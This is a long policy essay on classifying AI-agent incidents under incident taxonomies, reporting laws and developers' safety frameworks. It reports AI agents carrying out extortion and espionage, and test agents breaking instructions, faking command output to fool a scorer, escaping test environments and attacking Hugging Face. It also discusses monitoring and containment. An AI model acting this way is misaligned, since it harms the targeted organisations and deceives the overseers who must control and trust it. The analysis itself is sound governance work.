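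The OECD's incident monitor has so far relied on news stories. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the monitor to track which kinds of harm get more or less coverage, not how often they happen.

### Five incidents, coded

The table applies the MIT scheme to four real cases and to the example of a user who says only "extort money from businesses". The codes for the two 2025 campaigns come from the database, and the others follow Slattery and colleagues' definitions.

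| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing | What another careful coder might choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Human | Intentional | After | Entity "other", because the agent calculated the ransoms |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Human | Intentional | After | Entity "other", because the agent did most of the tactical work |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | Human | Intentional | After | Intent "other", because losing the key may have been a mistake |
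| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI | Unintentional | Before | Something different in every field |
| Only a criminal goal given | Human | Intentional | After | Entity "AI", because the agent made five of the six decisions |

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest to code. A coder who emphasizes that OpenAI weakened the safeguards and missed the warning signs could reasonably choose "human" as the entity. The code for intent depends on whose goal the coder considers. OpenAI didn't expect the attack, but many of the agents knowingly chose it as a way to pass a test. That could make it intentional under the paper's definition.

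Even the timing is unclear. Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed once end users, not just its developers, have it. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, but the rest used one that was already public. The right code is probably "Other", which the scheme uses for cases that fall both before and after deployment.

Stricter instructions could settle most of these disagreements, for example by having coders always judge intent from the point of view of the people involved. But the four criminal cases would still have the same codes as each other, and the same codes as a phishing email that someone wrote with a chatbot in 2023. The codes in these three fields would stay the same even if agents started choosing their own victims next year.

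### How often coders agree

There is little evidence on how consistently people apply the scheme. One reviewer coded each risk in the repository, and Slattery and colleagues haven't formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.

The MIT group also runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten of these incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the risk level under EU law, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

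The causal fields seemed easier to code. All eight language models in the test matched the reviewers' final, agreed codes more often than the two reviewers had matched each other at first. But the test used only ten incidents, and the researchers picked them to cover every kind of AI harm, from discrimination to misinformation, so probably few, if any, involved an agent making decisions for a criminal. High agreement also wouldn't show that the codes are informative, since two coders who both enter "human" for every delegated crime agree perfectly.

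The same limits apply to the tracker's statistics. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the tracker classifies about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2% as occurring before deployment. The 2% figure may be low partly because outsiders rarely learn what happens in a company's internal tests.

### What the catalog of attack techniques leaves out

Security companies classify attacks by method, often using ATT&CK, a catalog from the American nonprofit MITRE that gives each technique a number. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK to study 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to the catalog, yielding 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

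Every observation matched an entry in the catalog, but the catalog had no entry for an AI system that directs a whole attack, changes course when it finds something unexpected, or picks its own targets. Guru and colleagues consider these the behaviors that set the most dangerous users apart.

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign is their main example. They gave it the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several of the accounts they rated low-risk. It was unusual because Claude chained the techniques together and made tactical decisions between them. MITRE has its own entry for the campaign, and the introduction mentions "minimal human involvement". The techniques listed below it include getting access to an AI model, but the rest are mostly scanning, stealing passwords and copying data, each described as something the adversary used Claude Code to do.

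This gap matters less to someone defending a server, who has to block a stolen password whether a person or an AI decided to use it, but more to anyone trying to find out whether criminals are delegating more work to AI. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for decisions made by AI, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

The study can't establish how common delegation is, because its data come only from accounts that one company banned and that had enough detail to analyze. It excludes criminals who used other models or escaped detection. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also designed the score themselves, and Claude graded part of it.

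Of the 832 accounts, about 80% used Claude Code, which can act by itself, but only 54 used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Most of the 832 users wanted help preparing an attack, such as writing malware, and apparently did not delegate the break-in to Claude.

### What developers have to report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three laws define the term identically. Only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face; the other two take effect in January 2027. A developer has 15 days to report in California and will have 72 hours in New York.

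The definition covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes, which means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

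Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the last could apply. Arnold and Llerena say it arguably doesn't. They accept that the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, but they aren't sure that the agents deceived OpenAI. They also doubt that a break-in with limited financial damage shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

They were writing within days of OpenAI's announcement. METR later found that some agents faked the output of commands, which strengthens the case for deception. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is unclear whether that counts as deceiving the developer. The condition about catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet.

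Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company may need a full investigation to know whether an incident meets these conditions, even though reporting is meant to bring out such information. Even a mandatory report has to contain little more than the date and a short summary. They would require companies to report unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in areas like hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. A wider duty to report could give companies a reason not to look for problems, so Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymize some reports.

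An ordinary delegated crime fits the definition even less well than the Hugging Face attack. If someone repeated the summer 2025 extortion campaign today, with 17 victims and no injuries, the developer would probably have no duty to report it under these laws. In that campaign the user deceived the developer, but the law covers deception by the model.

Whether a death is reportable could also depend on whether the user misused the agent or the agent acted on its own. If an agent attacked a hospital against its user's orders and a patient died, the developer might have to report a loss of control. The same death might not be reportable if the user had ordered the attack, because the agent would have been under someone's control.

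The European Union's AI Act is broader. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
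- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition applies whether or not a user intended the harm, so a delegated attack that killed a hospital patient should qualify. An extortionist who published thousands of medical records might also trigger the duty to report, if regulators treated the leak as a breach of fundamental rights. It is less certain whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify, partly because the Act mainly covers models that companies have put on the market, and most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

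### A record of each decision

A better record would code each of the six decisions separately, with the evidence for each. The table does this for the JadePuffer attack of June 2026, which the MIT scheme classifies only as "human, intentional, after deployment".

| Decision | Who made it | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Probably user | Someone set up the operation, but Sysdig never saw the instructions | Medium |
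| Victim | User | Sysdig's account, and a password that the agent hadn't found itself | Fairly high |
| Methods | Agent | Speed of its corrections, and its response to text planted as a test | High |
| What to destroy | Agent | Comments in its code ranking the databases | Fairly high |
| What to demand | Unknown | The payment address could have come from the user or from training data | None |
| When to stop | Unknown | No evidence | None |

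The record would also need two fields for the case as a whole: whether any person wanted the harm, and whether the agent broke its user's instructions. In the Hugging Face attack, nobody wanted the harm, but the agent broke its user's instructions. In most of the criminal campaigns, someone wanted the harm and, as far as anyone knows, the agent didn't break its instructions. If an agent attacked a hospital against an extortionist's orders, both answers would be yes, and the MIT scheme has no way to record that combination.

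Coders need to be able to enter "unknown" for one decision without affecting the rest. For a similar reason, Guru and colleagues added the parts of their risk score instead of multiplying them. Multiplying would have given an account with no known victim a score of zero, however dangerous the malware its owner had written.

Under the CSET scheme, two people classify each incident independently before others review the result, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. The scheme has about 70 fields, and by September 2024 only 214 incidents had been coded with it, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). If two people each spent an hour on each of the tracker's 1,600 incidents, the work would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. But most incidents don't need such detailed coding. The largest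 group is scams, fake videos and other malicious uses, and in many of these the AI only produced something for a person to use. Coders could keep the longer record for cases in which an agent carried out many steps, and a language model could write a first draft for them to check.

Missing evidence is a harder problem than the effort involved. The AI Incident Database has 34 reports on the espionage campaign, but most retell or question Anthropic's account, so together they contain little more evidence than Anthropic chose to publish. Only the developer has the prompts, and it has its own interests in deciding what to release. It can make its model look safer by blaming the user, or make its discovery look more important by emphasizing the agent's independence. The founder of the AI Incident Database thinks the effort to collect safety data has probably stalled, and that companies' lawyers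 and engineers need to work together more closely to restart it.

A reporting law could require developers to fill in a record like this and keep the relevant logs, with private details removed before anything becomes public. If the criminal used a downloaded model, the developer may have no logs, and investigators would have to rely on whatever the criminal left behind.

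## Where does a delegated crime fall in developers' safety frameworks and in the new laws?

Most developers' safety frameworks would count a delegated extortion campaign as misuse, but the campaign would usually do too little damage to trigger any action under them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy naming the severe risks it tracks, the capability levels that trigger action and the safeguards it then requires. A clause in California and New York laws describes such a campaign much more closely and applies whether or not any person wanted the crime, but it covers only harm on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars.

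Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the policies METR first compared in 2024 set thresholds for what a model can do. Frameworks therefore classify models rather than incidents, and a small crime is relevant under them mainly as evidence that a model could commit a large one.

### Is hacking a severe risk?

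The three leading companies disagree about whether hacking belongs in a safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind track it, and Anthropic doesn't.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model rates as High if it can automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit software weaknesses that matter in practice. It rates as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets "given only a high level desired goal".

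That phrase comes close to describing complete delegation, and OpenAI published it in April 2025, before any of the documented campaigns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the company's first Critical model. OpenAI said it gave Astra that rating because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This reason matches the part of the definition about unknown flaws better than the part about goals.

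OpenAI's framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company considered it outdated, since most of it dates from December 2023. In November, OpenAI still used the framework's levels to rate its GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

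Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers AI that automates research. Anthropic reserves the policy for dangers such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and leaves other concerns largely to its Usage Policy, the rules its customers must follow.

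In practice, though, Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, and security professionals who need more can apply for one of three levels of access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). This system is probably more useful against an extortionist who delegates the work to an agent than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Claude Code couldn't check the cover story of the summer 2025 extortionist, but under the verification program Anthropic vets customers before lifting the restrictions. A criminal could still steal a verified customer's credentials. Anthropic could also loosen the restrictions without revising the policy, because they aren't part of it.

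Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company does more to prevent them. It counts cyberattacks as misuse. The April 2026 update added earlier warning levels that trigger a proportionate assessment, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks, to protect models from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. A thief could delegate crimes to a stolen model without the company's filters or monitoring.

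### The ability to act alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both used to treat a model's general ability to act alone as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but have since downgraded it. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could survive and spread by themselves. In 2024 the company turned it into a checkpoint for further evaluation, after concluding that the abilities it first had in mind didn't require its next level of protection. In 2025 OpenAI split up its "Model Autonomy" category, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and moving the rest to "research categories", which it studies but doesn't yet treat as full thresholds.

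Two of these research categories could cover delegated crime. The first, "long-range autonomy", is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has this ability and is also rated High or Critical in another category. The second covers models that can copy themselves, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

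Under that wording, it no longer matters whether a malicious user or the model came up with the crime. But an extortion agent that can't copy itself or resist shutdown doesn't fit the category, no matter how many firms it attacks.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold could also cover some cases in which a malicious person directs the AI. It concerns systems that could commit sabotage, and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". But people must also rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic mainly has in mind AI used inside AI companies and, later, governments, and an agent working for an extortionist is not in that position.

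Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has moved misalignment further from misuse. The previous version, 3.0, listed misuse, misalignment and automated AI research as separate risks. Version 3.1 merges misalignment with automated AI research.

| Framework | Misuse | Misalignment or autonomy | What triggers action | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Self-improvement; long-range autonomy and self-replication as research categories | High or Critical capability | Against misuse before release; against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
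| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Crossing one of four thresholds | Filters and access controls against users; monitoring and risk reports for the model |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Includes cyberattacks | Misalignment and automated AI research, assessed together | Tracked levels, then critical levels | Separate for each type of risk; stronger protection against theft for misuse |

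OpenAI's entry for safeguards comes from its rules for models with High cybersecurity capability. The company must guard against malicious users before releasing such a model to outsiders, and against misalignment before its own staff use the model on a large scale. These rules fit the extortion campaign, where the threat is a customer, and the attack on Hugging Face, where the threat was a model inside the company. They fit less well for the agent that disobeys an extortionist by attacking a hospital, because that agent is misaligned but works for a customer.

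### OpenAI's safeguards since the attack on Hugging Face

Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company hadn't monitored the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. That mistake left OpenAI without a safeguard against the model's misbehavior, which is a practical reason to assess ability and misbehavior together.

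OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. Models must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

During research, the main concern is a model escaping containment. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now trains models without live internet access, has teams of models try to break out of their test environments, and pauses the work automatically if one reaches the internet. Before employees can use a model more widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors catch unsafe actions.

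OpenAI names misuse in a heading only at the last stage, alongside misalignment. At that stage, outsiders test the protections against misuse, and the company monitors most external use. This order makes sense because an ordinary criminal can't use a model before its release. But it means most of these changes protect people from OpenAI's own agents and would do nothing about a customer who orders an extortion campaign.

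### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires them to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them easier for malicious people. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. An agent that extorts firms for its user would fall only under cyber offence, because the user can still direct it. Even then, the attacks would have to be large and sophisticated enough.

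The Code does have a way to connect the two risks, because developers must consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. One of the listed tendencies is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legal interests. An agent that extorts a firm on request is lawless in this sense even though its user fully controls it. A developer could therefore include this tendency in its assessment of cyber offence.

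### Crimes with no human supervision

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident by doing one of three things. Two of these are giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and evading the control of its developer or user.

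The third is conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

This clause defines the harm by what the model does and how little anyone supervises it, regardless of the user's intent. If an agent broke into a firm and demanded money, the clause would apply whether the user had typed "extort money from businesses" or asked for $100,000 by lawful means. Because an AI can't be guilty of a crime, a court only has to consider whether the same conduct would be a crime if a human did it. That still leaves some uncertainty, because extortion requires intent and the court would have to decide what the hypothetical human intended.

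Because the clause depends on how closely a person supervises the model, it covers a crime better when more of the work is delegated. A criminal who leaves an agent to run alone falls within it, but one who reviews and approves every attack probably doesn't, although his supervision makes the victims no better off. Even a cyberattack that killed hundreds of people might not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if a person had directed the model throughout.

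The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a broader clause. It covered a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. Harm caused by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, so the final text has much the same clause about unsupervised cyberattacks, extortion and theft.

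OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for both SB 53 and the European Code, lists cyber offense and loss of control as separate risks, as the Code does. But it adapts the California clause by defining loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A delegated extortion campaign could therefore count as loss of control even though the user remained in control.

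OpenAI's levels for loss of control measure how well a model handles complex work, how well it deceives people and whether it can avoid monitoring. They don't fit a delegated crime, because a model could score low on deception and still extort any firm its user names.

Attorney General Rob Bonta said in November 2026 that California had also sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reports. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards.

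### Three cases under each scheme

The table applies these schemes to the espionage campaign of September 2025, the example of a user who says only "extort money from businesses", and the attack on Hugging Face. It assumes in each case that the developer in question made the model.

| Scheme | Espionage campaign | Only a criminal goal given | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Cybersecurity; safeguards against misuse | Cybersecurity; safeguards against misuse | Cybersecurity; safeguards against misalignment |
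| Anthropic's policy | No threshold | No threshold | Misalignment, but only as evidence of a larger risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Misuse | Misuse | Misalignment and automated research |
| European code | Cyber offence | Cyber offence, if the attacks are large enough | Loss of control, though most agents ran on an unreleased model |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Probably none, because people supervised it | Unsupervised crime | Unsupervised crime; evading the developer's control |
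| Was the harm severe enough? | Probably not | No | No |
| What remains | Usage policy | Usage policy | The company's internal rules |

Most governments consider the espionage campaign the more serious of the two criminal cases, but SB 53 and RAISE probably don't cover it. The operators chose the targets and approved each break-in, which likely counts as meaningful oversight. Neither law defines "meaningful", so a court might disagree if it looked at how little time the operators spent.

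The California clause is the closest match in the table for the extortion example, and the campaign falls outside it only because the harm is too small. An agent would have to collect 2,000 ransoms of $500,000, roughly the highest demand in the 2025 campaign, to reach $1 billion, and a campaign spread over many victims might not count as a single incident. OpenAI's threshold is much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and reaching even $200 billion would take 400,000 ransoms of that size.

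A developer may still act against a crime that falls below the bar. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, and Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safety measures before a model reaches a critical level. Usage policies ban extortion of any size, and developers close accounts that break them. But a company usually doesn't have to show outsiders that it enforces its usage policy well, while a framework commits it to assessments and to publishing at least part of them.

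No usage policy would have helped in the Hugging Face case, because there was no customer. That left OpenAI's rules for its own tests, which had failed.

### What separate assessments can miss

Misuse assessments often measure "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. This assumes the person does the planning and needs help with the difficult parts. Someone who delegates a whole crime may not attempt any part of it, so how far the agent gets by itself matters much more than that person's skill.

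This problem is smaller in cybersecurity than it used to be. Both of OpenAI's levels cover attacks that a model carries out from beginning to end, so they would cover an extortionist with no technical knowledge who had a model do this.

Assessments of misalignment can make the opposite mistake of assuming that the user is honest. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case partly on the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment. These claims are reassuring to a company worried about a model secretly working against it, but less so about an agent working for an extortionist, because the agent has nothing to hide from its user and the user can help hide the crime from the developer.

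The report considers use by outside customers, but only for harm that misalignment causes. Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from misalignment to be less likely in customers' use than in its own internal use. The report also assesses misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered. This is closer to misuse by a malicious user, but it involves secretly training a model to have bad goals rather than giving an ordinary model a bad goal.

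A company could therefore do both assessments without ever testing a willing agent with a malicious goal. It might measure hacking ability with the safeguards off, check separately whether the customers' version refuses harmful requests, and look for misalignment by giving the model honest tasks. None of these tests would measure how often the customers' version, given a criminal goal and a good cover story, would complete an extortion campaign, or whether it would then respect a limit such as "leave hospitals alone". Outside testers who try to get past the safeguards may find out some of this, but they usually stop once the model has complied.

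Findings can also go to the wrong team. In July, Anthropic described its models' three intrusions as mostly an operational failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two alignment problems, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An extortionist would want an agent with that willingness. If only the alignment team acts on the finding, the company may underestimate how useful its model is to criminals.

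Investigations of misuse can also inform research on misalignment, because investigators who study abusive accounts see how agents behave when nobody is encouraging them to be careful. For example, the defacement by the agent Alex could interest misalignment researchers, even though Alex's user was a criminal.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* made a similar distinction, presenting the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as two separate developments. They involved different models, but the attack was also evidence about hacking ability.

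### Reasons to keep the categories

The attack on Hugging Face is also the best argument against merging the assessments. With the filters off, only the agents' own training was left to restrain them. A single rating for the complete product, with its filters on, might have looked fine. With separate assessments, a company must check whether each safeguard would hold without the others, as it would have to in tests, after a theft or when someone finds a jailbreak.

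Separate ratings are also easier for outsiders to follow. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic cited the recent incidents with its models. A combined score that also covered biological weapons might not have changed.

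Misalignment is also harder to test for than misuse. A company can hire people to act like criminals and will usually know whether they succeeded, but a model may recognize a misalignment test and behave well. If one assessment covered both risks, the stronger evidence about misuse could make the whole assessment look more solid than it is.

High severity thresholds also make sense. OpenAI wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and a company that had to produce a full risk assessment for every scam would have less time to assess the risks of biological weapons. But delegation makes small crimes easy to repeat. Thresholds for a single incident don't cover an agent that does $10,000 of damage to each of 100,000 people, even though the total is $1 billion.

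The arguments for keeping the categories separate seem stronger than the arguments for merging them. Separate categories still allow for additional tests and safeguards for cases that fall between them.

### Joint tests

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind already recommend combining safeguards when a scenario mixes risks. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic wants developers to make a single strong argument that covers threats from outside users, malicious employees and the model itself. But the company doesn't commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally, and this one applies only to AI much more capable than an extortionist needs.

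OpenAI is working on something similar for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments that the risk is acceptable. A safety case could easily cover malicious users, though OpenAI's early guidelines focus on technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment.

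A joint test for delegated crime could be fairly simple. Testers would take the version of an agent that customers use and give it the same attack with the instructions from each of the four versions of the extortion campaign, which range from directing every step to stating a lawful goal. They would record whether the agent refuses, how far it gets and whether it breaks any limits in the instructions. Comparing the results for the criminal and lawful goals would show how much the crime depends on a malicious user.

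Testing ten kinds of attack this way would take 40 scenarios instead of ten, each with many runs because agents behave differently every time. Building fake companies realistic enough to fool the agent would probably cost more than the extra runs. Testers would also be sending capable agents to commit extortion, so a gap in the test environment could put real firms at risk. Companies couldn't publish all the results without telling criminals which instructions work best.

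### Thresholds based on outcomes

Another approach is to define a risk by the harm, regardless of who wanted it. SB 53 does this for unsupervised crimes, and OpenAI does it in its research category for crimes committed on instruction or on the model's own initiative. OpenAI says it may make that category a tracked one, which would turn the wording into a real threshold. The category would cover ordinary delegated crime if OpenAI dropped the requirement that the model also be able to copy itself.

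Legislators could also count the damage across a whole campaign instead of a single incident, but the 2025 extortion campaign would still fall far below California's threshold. If all 17 organizations had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. A threshold low enough to include the campaign would also cover many ordinary frauds, and developers would have to write assessments for all of them. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones.

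Outcomes are also hard to predict before a model's release. A developer can measure whether an agent gets into a test network, but it has to guess how many criminals will use the agent and how much victims will lose. So outcome thresholds probably work better alongside capability thresholds than in place of them.

### Shared monitoring

OpenAI has gone furthest in building one monitoring system for both misuse and misalignment. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for internal traffic. Probes first read the model's internal activity, a second model reviews what the probes flag, AI agents investigate further, and people respond to the most serious cases. The document also describes safeguards for outside use of Astra.

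According to Constantin, the new monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. Half an hour is a long time for an extortion agent, since the JadePuffer agent got its encryption program running on a victim's server in under six minutes.

Customers are harder to monitor than employees. A company can pause its own research whenever an alarm goes off, but pausing a customer's agent in the middle of a job could do damage if the alarm is false. Customers also have a stronger claim to privacy. To tell misuse from misalignment, the monitor has to keep the customer's original instruction along with a record of the agent's actions.

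Developers can't monitor models that run on other companies' servers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require security measures from developers, users and "inference providers", the companies that host and run AI models for others. The rule could cover criminals who rent servers to run downloaded models, if hosts had to look for abuse as well as protect their own systems. But it would be costly for small hosts, and criminals with enough hardware of their own could avoid it.
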